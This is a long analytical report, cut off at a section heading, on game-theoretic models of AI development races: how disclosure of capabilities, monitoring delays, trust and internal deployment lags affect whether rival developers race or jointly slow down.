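The winner gets a utility of 1 if its AI works, and everyone gets 0 after a disaster. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if enmity is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if enmity is 1.

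Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for three conditions: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows everyone's. In the table, *n* is the number of teams, *x* is the winner's capability and Δ (delta) is the gap in capability between the top two teams. If a formula gives a safety level above 1, the level is set to 1. The risks are for an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2.

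| What each team knows | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster, two teams | Risk of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(*en*) | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/*e* | 42% | 67% |

When teams know nothing about capabilities, they all choose the same safety level, *s*. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *se* more than losing, so the team's expected gain is ε*se*/µ. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut lowers its payoff by ε, so its expected loss is ε/*n*. The gain and loss balance when *s* = µ/(*en*). With two teams and µ = 2*e*, *s* is 1, which means complete safety.

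When teams know their own capability, the less capable ones take more risks. With two teams, a team of capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/2. The winner's capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk is 1/3.

When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader only has to cut safety enough to make overtaking unattractive. If the leader chooses safety *s* and leads by Δ in capability, the second team can draw level by choosing *s* − Δ, and winning would then be worth roughly *s* − Δ to it. Losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* measures how much a team minds a rival winning. The two are equal when *s* is Δ/*e*, so that is the most safety the leader can choose without making it worthwhile to overtake.

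Publicizing capabilities makes close races much more dangerous and lopsided races a little safer, and it increases the risk on average over all possible pairs of teams. If two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.3 and each knows only its own, the winner chooses a safety of 0.75 and the risk is 25%. If both capabilities are public, the winner chooses a safety of only 0.2 and the risk is 80%. If the capabilities are 1.8 and 0.5, publicity reduces the risk from 10% to zero, because the leader can see that it is safe from competition.

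As capability becomes more important, the risk falls overall, but making capabilities public multiplies it by a larger factor. When capabilities are private, a reckless team can win only if every team is weak, whereas when they are public, it can win if the top two teams are close in capability, which happens more often. With two teams and a µ of 10, the risk is 1.3% when capabilities are private and 9.7%, about seven times as high, when they are public.

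This supports silence less strongly than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, danger increases the more teams know about each other, but the body of the paper contains an exception for low enmity and low µ. For instance, if enmity is 0.5 and µ is 1, publicity reduces the risk with two teams from 56% to 42%. The safest condition is also the least realistic today. Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013 that researchers were close to it, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now have their own models and test results, so a disclosure moves them from the table's second row to its third. With five teams, that hardly changes the risk.

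Armstrong and colleagues find only one equilibrium for each condition, so their model has no tipping point. News can change how much safety the teams give up, but it can't shift them from one self-fulfilling outcome to another.

### Adding luck to the race

In *Racing to the precipice* the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed this assumption. They had in mind two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, such as a powerful AI system or a biological weapon. If one state's score is ahead by *d*, its chance of winning is

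1/(1 + exp(−*md*))

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1, a 65% chance when *m* is 6 and an 88% chance when *m* is 20. As *m* approaches infinity, the model turns into the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

Whether disclosure is dangerous depends on decisiveness (*m*). In Emery-Xu and colleagues' example, where µ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. When *m* is low, luck matters a great deal and a slightly higher score barely changes the odds, so two close rivals have little reason to cut corners. Publicity then does little harm and some good. A weak state that doesn't know how far behind it is may cut corners because it could win by luck, but it competes less if it learns that it is far behind.

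Publicity may do little harm even in a decisive race. With the same µ and enmity, the formulas for a race without luck give a risk of about 49% whether capabilities are private or public. So in this example, publicity adds danger only in races that are fairly decisive but still depend partly on luck.

Is AI development decisive? Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology iterates on an existing one and people understand how effort turns into results. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long a bomb would take. It increased its spending drastically, and in 1945 it went ahead with the first test although some physicists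 still worried that the explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

Frontier AI developers mostly improve on models they already have, so their position looks more like that of the atomic bomb's developers in 1942 than in 1939. If so, disclosures have become more dangerous over time. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warned that hype about rapid progress could make states cut corners needlessly, and cited a survey in which experts put human-level AI decades away. The warning still makes sense, but the timelines Hassabis and Amodei gave at Davos were far shorter than the survey's.

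Another extension of the model makes ignorance less safe. The basic model counts only the winner's safety, but in practice several developers release powerful AI systems, and any of them could cause a disaster. If the winner's and the loser's safety count equally, each team bears only part of the harm from its own carelessness. In the earlier example of two teams that know nothing, the risk then rises from zero to 50%.

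Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the model with some historical races. The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957 is their example of a public disclosure between close rivals. President Eisenhower treated the American satellite programme as urgent only after the launch, and the United States put its own satellite into orbit within four months. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990 without provoking a race.

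In the late 1950s the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of them as early as 1959. The United States raced to catch up. By the time it discovered the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues blame the lack of credible information about Soviet capabilities, and suggest that proof might have prevented the race. Proof that the Soviet Union was far behind would have reassured the United States. Even if the Soviet Union had been far ahead, proof might have discouraged the United States from racing, as the model predicts. In either case, silence and boasting did more harm than accurate news would have done.

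These cases illustrate the theory but don't test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to fit its predictions. South Africa is also an awkward example of a small gap, since the superpowers were far ahead of it.

Other models differ on whether close races are more dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which examines when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe, a moderately hostile laggard doesn't use the technology unless it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a model by Stafford and colleagues in which a larger gap increases the risk when enmity is high and reduces it only when enmity is low. News of a large lead might therefore be no safer than news of a narrow one when the competitors are bitter enemies.

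### Different kinds of openness

Developers can be open about their methods, results, safety techniques or plans, and these don't all have the same effect on a race. Bostrom considered each separately in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017).

Bostrom worried most about openness in science and source code. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data, so more of them are close to the front. A leader might then be unable to pause without losing its lead. He imagines a system that is fully functional but needs six more months of work before its makers can control it. In a tight race, a team that did the work might lose the lead to a less careful one. A team might also lose it by adopting a safety measure that made its AI much slower. A leader that was far enough ahead could do either and stay in front.

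Sharing safety techniques seemed to him "unambiguously good", provided that it didn't reveal too much else. He also favoured openness about goals and governance, because a developer that expects to benefit from a rival's success has less reason to sacrifice safety to beat it.

Nick Bostrom called the effect of openness about capabilities mixed. He argued that governments and the public could prepare better if they knew what was coming, and that they wouldn't need technical details to do so. But he also said that openness could make a race worse, based on models like the one he had published with Armstrong and Shulman.

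In that model, publishing methods makes Δ smaller, while publicising a benchmark score reveals Δ to rivals. A developer that keeps its methods secret and advertises its results avoids the harm that worried Bostrom most, but it may still provoke a rival that learns how close it is.

Bostrom thought the costs of openness also depend on timing. Information released long before the critical stage will have spread by then anyway, so a developer might start out open and become secretive later. But a developer that can become secretive at any time hasn't really committed to sharing the benefits of AI, and making that commitment is one of the main reasons to be open.

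### Why more public information can do harm

Economists have a more general argument that public news can be harmful, and it doesn't involve a race. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) models many people who each choose an action that they want to suit conditions nobody knows exactly. Each also wants to be close to what the others choose, but one person's gain from being closer is another's loss, so the group as a whole benefits only when actions suit the conditions. These people could be developers choosing how fast to go, who care both about how dangerous AI is and about keeping pace with each other.

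Everyone sees a public signal *y* with precision *P* and a private signal *x* with precision *Q*. If *r* is the weight that people put on matching each other, in equilibrium they each choose

(*Py* + (1 − *r*)*Qx*)/(*P* + (1 − *r*)*Q*)

The factor 1 − *r* reduces the influence of private evidence. As with the publicity multiplier, people rely on public news more than its accuracy warrants because it helps them predict what others will do. Any error in the news then affects everyone at once.

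Suppose *r* is 3/4 and *Q* is 1. Without any public signal, the average squared error of people's actions is 1. Suppose they then receive a public signal with a precision of 1/8. If people cared only about conditions, they would give it a weight of 1/9, and the error would fall to 0.89. In equilibrium they give it a weight of 1/3, and the error rises to 1.33, which leaves the group worse off than it was without the signal.

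Svensson (2006), in a comment also called *Social Value of Public Information*, showed how special this case is. Making the public signal more precise does harm only if

*P*/*Q* < (2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*)

and the right-hand side is never more than 1/8, which it reaches when *r* is 3/4. If *r* is 1/2 or less, more precision never does harm. So the variance of the public signal's error must be more than eight times that of a private one. Svensson found this very unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on economic forecasting than any private firm does.

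Morris, Shin and Tong (2006) accepted these conclusions in a reply, but noted that releasing news is often a yes-or-no decision. News improves on silence only if its precision is more than (2*r* − 1)*Q*, which is half the private precision when *r* is 3/4 and 80% of it when *r* is 0.9. They also described a case where the public signal shares an error with everybody's private signals, as it might when conventional wisdom is wrong. A central bank can then do better by ignoring the source that contains the shared error, even though this makes its announcement less precise. AI developers that judge their own models by the same flawed benchmarks could have a similar problem.

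Svensson's defence of transparency relies on a well-informed public source, and AI has no counterpart to a central bank. Developers probably know far more about the dangers of their own unreleased models than they could learn from a leak, so a sensational leak about danger could mislead them. But they have little private evidence about rivals' progress, and a benchmark score may be the best information they can get. The argument about overreaction is therefore weakest for news of rivals' progress, which is the kind that worried Armstrong and colleagues.

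A stronger argument against disclosure comes from Angeletos and Pavan's *Efficiency and Welfare with Complementarities and Asymmetric Information* (2005) and its published successor, *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (2007). They separated the accuracy of people's information from its publicity, the extent to which people share the same errors. If people's choices are already the best for the group given what they know, more accuracy always helps, and more publicity helps if the choices are strategic complements. Publicity can do harm when people want to match each other more than is good for the group, as in Morris and Shin's game. In other settings, matching is good for the group. Hellwig, for example, studied firms setting prices and found that public announcements always help because they make prices less dispersed.

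Accurate information can do harm if people would choose badly even when fully informed. Angeletos and Pavan's model includes a simple case in which people don't try to match each other and the group wouldn't benefit if they did. In that case, better information, public or private, makes the group worse off if people respond to it more than twice as strongly as would be best. Suppose a breakthrough makes leadership in AI more valuable, and each developer speeds up by 10% when 4% would be best for all of them. Uncertainty about the breakthrough would weaken this response and leave the developers better off.

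That seems a fair description of a race, where each developer gets the rewards of its own speed but shares the danger with everyone. The same reasoning also limits the case for silence. Because developers bear only part of the danger, they presumably respond too weakly to news about hazards, and more accurate news of that kind would help. (The model has a large number of small players and only one equilibrium, so it can't capture everything about a handful of large developers.)

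### What silence would hide

This view leaves room for some disclosure. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams keep their knowledge to themselves when capability matters a lot or enmity is high, and share more when both are low. They put at least as much hope in reducing enmity by merging projects or agreeing on common aims. Emery-Xu and colleagues would add that a developer with a large lead should prove it, so that laggards don't cut corners in a race they can't win. In *The IAEA Solution*, a leader can sometimes avoid a race by sharing other discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology.

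The problem with selective disclosure is that if developers published only their large leads, rivals would learn to interpret silence as a sign of a close race. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat what each side knows as fixed and leave developers' choice of what to disclose to later work.

Silence also hides a rival's weakness, and a developer that hears nothing may assume the worst, as the US Air Force did about Soviet missiles. Albert Einstein, who had urged the American government to take the possibility of an atomic bomb seriously, later said he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

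The main weakness of the view is that secrecy about capabilities also hides a developer's restraint from its rivals. In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, teams never observe how careful their rivals are, and instead infer it from what they know about capabilities. A team therefore can't earn its rivals' trust by being careful, and they can't respond by being careful too. This omission is serious in a coordination game, where developers hold back only if they trust each other to do the same. Armstrong and colleagues concede in a footnote that secrecy can get in the way of building trust. If a developer delayed a model for six months of testing and told nobody, its rivals couldn't distinguish the delay from six months of racing.

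## The view that openness makes joint restraint possible

If developers can watch one another and change course, openness can help them slow down together, a benefit that the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu leave out. A developer can slow down in the hope that others will see this and do the same, and it has less reason to break a joint slowdown if others would notice.

Fudenberg and Koh worked out part of this argument in *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops can never restart. In their later paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can change speed at any time.

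### Stopping for good, in full view

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that advance at the same speed. A disaster would end their profits forever, and the risk of one never falls as the technology improves. Once both firms stop, the risk ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

If each firm sees at once when the other stops, no equilibrium takes the race past the point where a firm would stop if its rival's technology were frozen level with its own. Further progress would raise such a firm's profit by some percentage a year, at the risk of losing everything. The firm does best to continue until the annual risk of that loss is as large as the annual growth in profit. If firm A stops at this point, firm B sees that its rival is now frozen and stops too. A therefore knows that it can end the danger for both firms by stopping.

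There is also a lower limit, the point where a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, firms compete for shares of a prize. If better technology enlarges a firm's prize but not its share, the two limits coincide and both firms stop after 1.0 units of progress, when the hazard is 0.3 per unit of time. If better technology also gives it a moderately larger share, the limits are 1.9 and 3.5. In the equilibrium they calculate for this case, both firms continue to 3.5, where the hazard is 0.8. Perfect visibility keeps the race from going on forever, but competition can still make it much more dangerous.

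### When news of a stop travels slowly

Now suppose a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. During the delay, a firm that stops first loses business to its rival while the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes self-enforcing, because neither firm gains by stopping when the other will race until it hears of a stop. A disaster is then certain to happen eventually.

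Fudenberg and Koh solve a simple version of this exactly. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of α per year, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of β, the hazard is a constant λ (lambda), and the firm discounts future profit at a rate of *r*. λ is larger than α, so firms that saw each other perfectly would both stop immediately. Endless racing is self-enforcing when the average delay is longer than

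(λ − α + β)/(*r*α)

In their illustration, α is 0.5, β is 0.25, λ is 1 and *r* is 0.1. Measured in years of current profit, stopping together is worth 10, racing forever is worth 1.2, and stopping while the rival races on without ever finding out is worth 0.7. If the unit of time is a year, the delay has to average more than 15 years before endless racing can sustain itself. It's hard to imagine an AI developer stopping for that long without its rivals noticing. But the result depends heavily on the values chosen. If α and *r* are both 0.2, β is 0.01 and λ is 0.21, a delay of just over six months is enough.

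Even when news travels fast enough to rule out an endless race, each firm would rather stop second than first, so both may keep racing for a while past the frozen-rival point, which game theorists call a war of attrition. With sufficiently fast news, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average delay in news. A firm gains little by outlasting a rival that will hear of its stop within weeks, and every extra week of joint racing harms both.

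### Trust, and why faster news can hurt

So far each firm has known that the other would respond rationally to a stop. Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever it sees. They call such a rival "crazy", though a company that didn't believe in the danger would behave the same way. Trust here is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational.

When trust is low, every equilibrium is an endless race, even if both firms are in fact rational. When trust is moderate, there are equilibria where two rational firms stop together immediately and others where they race forever. When trust is high, endless racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm would gain by stopping first and letting a rational rival follow.

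The boundaries between these zones depend on how quickly firms find out about a stop. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to the earlier illustration, with time in years.

| Average delay | Every equilibrium is an endless race if trust is below | Endless racing is not an equilibrium if trust is above |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6.9% | 30% |
| 2 years | 8.7% | 17% |
| 1 year | 11.1% | 11.1% |
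| 6 months | 7.9% | 7.9% |

These percentages are low because the hazard in the illustration is so large that even a small chance of a joint stop is valuable. They are not estimates of how much trust Anthropic and Google DeepMind would need. How the percentages change with the delay is more interesting than how high they are. Two firms with a trust of 8.3% can stop together if the delay is four years, are bound to race if it is two years or one year, and can stop together again if it is six months.

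To see why, suppose the two firms plan to stop on the same day. Each could secretly carry on until it had confirmation that the other had stopped. If the rival is rational and keeps to the plan, stopping on the day is worth 10. Waiting for confirmation is worth 4.1 if the news takes four years to arrive, 5.5 if it takes two years and 8.1 if it takes six months, because faster news shortens the dangerous period of racing alone. Waiting also protects a firm from a crazy rival, against which racing on is worth 1.2 and stopping only 0.7. Faster news therefore makes waiting more tempting, and a plan to stop together can fail because both firms are waiting.

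Faster news also makes stopping first more attractive. A firm that stops alone against a rational rival gets 2.2 when the news is delayed by four years, 3.2 at two years and 6.3 at six months. At six months, this is enough for firms with a trust of 8.3% to give up an endless race, and they no longer need to stop at the same moment. The chance that two rational firms both race forever also falls as trust grows, to less than 1% with a six-month delay and a trust of 50%.

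This complicates the case for improving transparency gradually. Two developers that don't trust each other much could be worse off with somewhat better monitoring than with poor monitoring, and better off only once monitoring became very good.

### Slowing down without stopping

Few people in the industry propose stopping for good. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing progress in capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up, and that Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon expressed support. A company that slows down in this way can speed up again at any time, so *Racing to Ruin* doesn't describe its situation well.

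In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, two firms each choose a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety advances by itself at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster can end both firms' profits, but only while the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of safety, so a pause doesn't remove the danger until safety has caught up. α and β mean the same as before, but α is now larger than β, so profits grow at a rate of α − β if both firms race.

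Suppose that the firms start level with each other and with safety, and that the hazard is a constant λ whenever capability is ahead. If both pace, advancing at speed *g*, their profits grow at *g*(α − β) and they face no danger. If both race, their profits grow faster but they face the hazard. In years of current profit, the two outcomes are worth

pacing: 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β))

racing: 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ)

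Joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing when the hazard λ is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β). If *g* is 0.5 and α − β is 0.1, racing adds five percentage points to the annual growth of profits, and a hazard of 5% a year exactly cancels that gain.

Pacing becomes an equilibrium when the hazard rises above 5% a year, but racing also remains one until the hazard is above (1 − *g*)α, which is 15% a year if α is 0.3 and β is 0.2. Firms may therefore still race when the hazard is between 5% and 15%.

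| Hazard when capability is ahead of safety | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Racing only |
| 5% to 15% a year | Racing and pacing |
| Above 15% a year | Pacing only |

Pacing can't last below the lower cutoff because either firm can break away and do at least as well as in a joint race. The danger depends only on the more advanced firm, so a firm that breaks away faces no more danger than in a joint race, and its slower rival does less damage to its profits. The upper cutoff contains α instead of α − β because it applies to a firm whose rival will race whatever happens. If that firm has a lead, it can reduce the danger for a while by slowing down to speed *g*. It then gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α a year, and its rival's progress hurts it just as much as before, so slowing down is worthwhile only if the hazard is larger than (1 − *g*)α.

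Both firms prefer pacing in most of the middle range, but they may race because each expects the other to. This is the coordination game of the report's first payoff table. The range is (1 − *g*)β wide, so the more a rival's progress reduces a firm's profits, the wider the range of hazards in which whether they race depends on what each expects of the other. Faster progress in safety lowers both cutoffs, because racing then offers less extra growth. With *g* at 0.8, the cutoffs are 2% and 6%. If the hazard increases as capability gets further ahead, the same cutoffs apply with λ replaced by the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same.

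In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, racing and slowing down have similar payoffs. A firm with a small lead must decide whether to slow down and let its rival catch up. In units of the firm's initial rate of profit, racing immediately is worth 0.345. Slowing down is worth 0.340 if the rival keeps racing after it catches up, and their formulas give 0.370 if the rival joins in pacing. The leader should therefore slow down if it thinks the chance that its rival will join is more than about 17%, provided it can see immediately whether the rival has done so.

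Firms can also sustain pacing with a threat. Both pace as long as neither has broken away, and if either does, both race forever. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, when the hazard never exceeds (1 − *g*)α, this threat sustains pacing exactly when each firm always prefers joint pacing to joint racing. The arrangement relies on tipping, because news that a rival has leapt ahead sets off the race, and firms avoid leaping ahead because they know this will happen.

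### Secret progress inside the company

The threat works only if rivals find out. Developers use models internally before releasing them, and outsiders may not know how capable those models are. Fudenberg and Koh cite a May 2026 report by the evaluation organisation METR for this gap. They represent it as a fixed lag between a firm's developing a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the model.

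A firm that secretly starts racing has the whole lag before its rival can react. With *g* at 0.5 and a six-month lag, it builds a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races too. A longer lag means a larger lead and a stronger temptation to race.

The longest lag at which pacing can survive depends heavily, by their formula, on how fierce the competition is. In both columns of this table, *g* is 0.5, *r* is 0.15 and α − β is 0.1, so joint pacing has the same value in both columns, as does joint racing. The columns differ only in how much a lead is worth.

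| Hazard per year | Longest lag, mild rivalry (α = 0.3, β = 0.2) | Longest lag, fierce rivalry (α = 1, β = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
| 6% | 12 months | 3 months |
| 8% | 3.1 years | 7 months |
| 10% | 5.8 years | 12 months |

If the hazard is at least (1 − *g*)α, firms can sustain pacing however long the lag. But with a lag, joint racing is also an equilibrium, whatever the hazard. A firm tied with a racing rival can't make anyone safer by slowing down alone, so it has no reason to slow down if it expects the rival to race. Shorter lags make restraint possible in more circumstances but don't guarantee it.

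There is no good general measure of how long real lags are, but individual cases suggest months. According to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4. In the table's case of fierce rivalry, a six-month lag is short enough for pacing if the hazard is 8%, but too long if it is 6%. The lag may also grow. Of 20 interviewees who clearly addressed whether developers would release models capable of AI research, half expected developers to keep them internal and only 20% expected a public release.

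Caution causes part of this lag. If a developer tests a model for six months before releasing it, its rivals' knowledge of what it has built can be six months out of date.

Developers can close the gap in public knowledge without releasing a model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic published detailed benchmark results for its Mythos model before releasing it, including a large jump in its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic also said that its staff had used the model widely during the later stages of its development. Such openness is the exception, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes public knowledge of advanced models as limited, particularly for systems that companies use only internally.

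On the other hand, secrets may matter less than the lag suggests. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*, about what people learn by working inside an AI company, suggests that employees may hear about some capabilities early but that many things are public anyway. ChatGPT's success seems to have surprised even people who had worked on it. A developer might not know how valuable its secret lead was, which would weaken the temptation to build one.

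The model probably understates the temptation to cheat in another way. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a hidden AI system brings its owner neither profit nor danger until it is deployed. But *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that companies can use their most capable systems to speed up AI research, so decisions that outsiders can't examine affect how soon later systems arrive. A secret lead could then grow much faster than it does in the model. The danger could also begin before any outsider knew about it. That might discourage a cautious developer from cheating, but it would expose rivals to a risk they couldn't see.

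### Exact signals and real announcements

These models differ most from the AI industry in how reliable each firm's information about its rivals is. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that hears its rival has stopped can be certain of it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms see each other's capabilities exactly, though sometimes late. Real AI developers learn about their rivals through press releases, benchmark scores and rumours.

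Noisy measurements lengthen the lag. Suppose that benchmarks can measure a developer's capability only to within three months of full-speed progress, and that *g* is 0.5. A developer that breaks a joint slowdown gains half a month on its rivals every month, so the difference takes six months to become clear. If *g* is 0.8, it takes 15 months. Any delay before the developer lets others test the model adds to this lag.

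Noise also causes false alarms, and permanent racing is a poor response to them. With a hazard of 10% a year, an *r* of 0.15 and the other values as before, joint pacing without mistakes is worth 10 years of current profit, and joint racing is worth 6.7. Suppose that about once a decade, on average, somebody wrongly concludes that a rival has broken away, and everyone races from then on. Pacing is then worth 8.3, which is still better than racing from the start, but it has a 39% chance of collapsing within five years even if nobody cheats. A more forgiving response would make pacing last longer but would also reduce the penalty for cheating.

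Developers also choose what they disclose, and they have more commercial reason to announce what their models can do than how slowly they are going. When they do report restraint, rivals often can't verify it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported Altman's statement that the Hugging Face breach, a security incident named after a platform for sharing AI models, had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. A rival that believed him would have learned something useful about OpenAI's willingness to slow down. But it couldn't treat the statement as the conclusive signal described in *Racing to Ruin*, because a developer could pause one training run and continue others, or resume the paused run a week later.

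More detailed disclosure could help with this but still provoke the reaction it is meant to prevent. Charnock and colleagues want developers to reveal how much of their computing power goes to internal models, but warn that news of a large shift towards internal use could make competitors feel compelled to speed up their own research. They therefore propose that developers publish only summaries and give the sensitive details to auditors and regulators. That would improve oversight, but rivals can't learn from a confidential report whether it's safe to slow down. Joint restraint requires someone to give them at least a reliable answer to that question, which is one reason Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedding evaluators in each company.

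The case for openness is therefore much stronger for news about developers' conduct than for capability announcements in general. A verified report that a developer has kept to an agreed pace would provide the information the models require. A surprise benchmark record might show only that a rival had been racing for the past six months, and would come too late to stop that rival from gaining a lead.

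Even perfect information does not stop developers from racing if they consider the danger small, because each finds the extra growth worth the risk. When the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), no lag is short enough to sustain pacing. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster, and note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about harm to others.

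## The view that incentives decide and news changes little

If racing or restraint is dominant, meaning it is a developer's best choice whatever its rivals do, no announcement can tip the developer toward the other. On this view, the size of the prize and the danger is the best guide to how fast developers will go, and news about rivals adds little.

The version about racing is better known. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any arms-control deal would be extremely unstable around the arrival of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), because each side could so easily break it to gain a decisive lead. The commentator Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that nuclear deterrence has no counterpart in AI, because a country that has held back can't retaliate once its rival switches on a superintelligence that obeys it. Ikaxas, a philosophy teacher who posts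 on the forum LessWrong, quotes and disagrees with both of them in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026).

### Two countries and a shared cost

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) worked out when racing is dominant. Their model has two countries that each choose between restraint, which means a baseline speed, and racing, which means going faster and giving less attention to risk. One country is sure to develop AGI first. It gets a payoff of *F*, and the other gets *L*. If both go at the same speed, each has a 50% chance of coming first. A country that restrains itself while its rival races has a smaller chance, *x*. If either country races, both lose *c*, which stands for catastrophes such as losing control of the AI or a war between great powers.

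Racing raises a country's chance of coming first by 1/2 − *x*, whether it pulls ahead of a restrained rival or catches up with a racing one. The expected benefit is

*g* = (1/2 − *x*)(*F* − *L*)

Suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and *x* is 1/4, so that *g* is 2. One country's payoffs are then:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 6 | 4 − *c* |
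| **Race** | 8 − *c* | 6 − *c* |

If *c* is 1, racing is better by 1 against a restrained rival and by 2 against a racing one, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is 3, restraint is better by 1 against a restrained rival, so they are in a coordination game. These margins match the two payoff tables in the background section. In general, racing is dominant when *g* is greater than *c*. The trust a country needs before it will restrain itself, called θ in the global-games section, is *g*/*c*. So despite its title, the RAND report describes a prisoner's dilemma only for some values of *c*.

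Racing is always better against a racing rival, however large *c* is, because the model assumes that one racer creates the whole danger and a second adds nothing. Abraham and colleagues mention that later work could change this assumption. If the danger counted for 3 with one racer and 6 with two, restraint would be worth 1 against a racing rival, racing would be worth 0, and restraint would be dominant.

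Abraham and colleagues also consider a race over many rounds. AGI could arrive in any round, and until it does, countries earn something from gradual progress. If steady development earned more per round than being the only racer, joint restraint could be an equilibrium even with *g* above *c*. The opposite seems more likely for companies, since a faster developer presumably wins customers. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and a lone racer earns 0.2 more per round than it would under joint restraint. If players stick to one speed throughout, their formula then requires *c* to exceed *g* by 1.8, so a cost of 3 would no longer be enough to make restraint possible.

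### How the disaster can drop out of the comparison

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, starts later, when two sides are already racing and each must decide whether to deploy its AGI before the other does. The AGI is worth *V* and works safely with probability π. Deploying it costs *I*, a catastrophe costs each side *D*, and the side that comes second gets a share *S* of the benefits. The payoffs are

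deploying first: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

following: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a side compares them. Deploying first is better whenever *V* is more than *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π), and that threshold doesn't contain *D*.

Suppose π is 1/2, *D* is 10, *I* is 1 and the winner takes everything. Each side wants to deploy first if *V* is more than 2, but deployment has a positive expected payoff only if *V* is more than 12. Tan calls the values of *V* between 2 and 12 the "suicide region". If *V* is 8, deploying first is worth −2 and following is worth −5. Doubling *D* to 20 changes these payoffs to −7 and −10. Deploying first is still better by 3, and the region now runs from 2 to 22.

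Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that doesn't strike can expect to survive. In the AGI model, waiting doesn't prevent the disaster, because the rival still deploys just as soon and with the same chance of failure. This assumption produces the whole result and amounts to considering only the right-hand column of the RAND table, where *c* also made no difference. Tan acknowledges that Abraham and colleagues consider the choice before a race begins, whereas the preemption model takes the rival's acceleration as given.

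The size of the catastrophe, *D*, matters again if the rival might hold back. If Tan's example includes a probability *p* that the rival will wait, and nothing happens when both sides wait, deploying is better than waiting by 3 − 5*p*. A side will then wait if *p* is more than 0.6. If *D* is 20, the advantage of deploying is 3 − 10*p*, and the threshold falls to 0.3. Adding *p* turns Tan's model, in which trust was irrelevant, into a coordination game.

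Even without changes, Tan's model makes only some news irrelevant. A warning that raises *D* has no effect if both sides think their AIs are equally safe. But people who run AI companies often believe that their own AI would be safer than a rival's. If one side thinks its chance of success is 0.2 higher than its rival's, stopping the rival from deploying first is worth an extra 2 when *D* is 10 and an extra 4 when *D* is 20. A warning that raises *D* could therefore make that side more eager to deploy.

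News of a rival's progress also matters. Tan expects that if reliable monitoring showed a rival was far from deployment, the leader could stop worrying about preemption and weigh the danger properly. If it showed a rival was about to deploy, a side that was behind might rush out an unsafe system first.

### What more competitors do to the incentives

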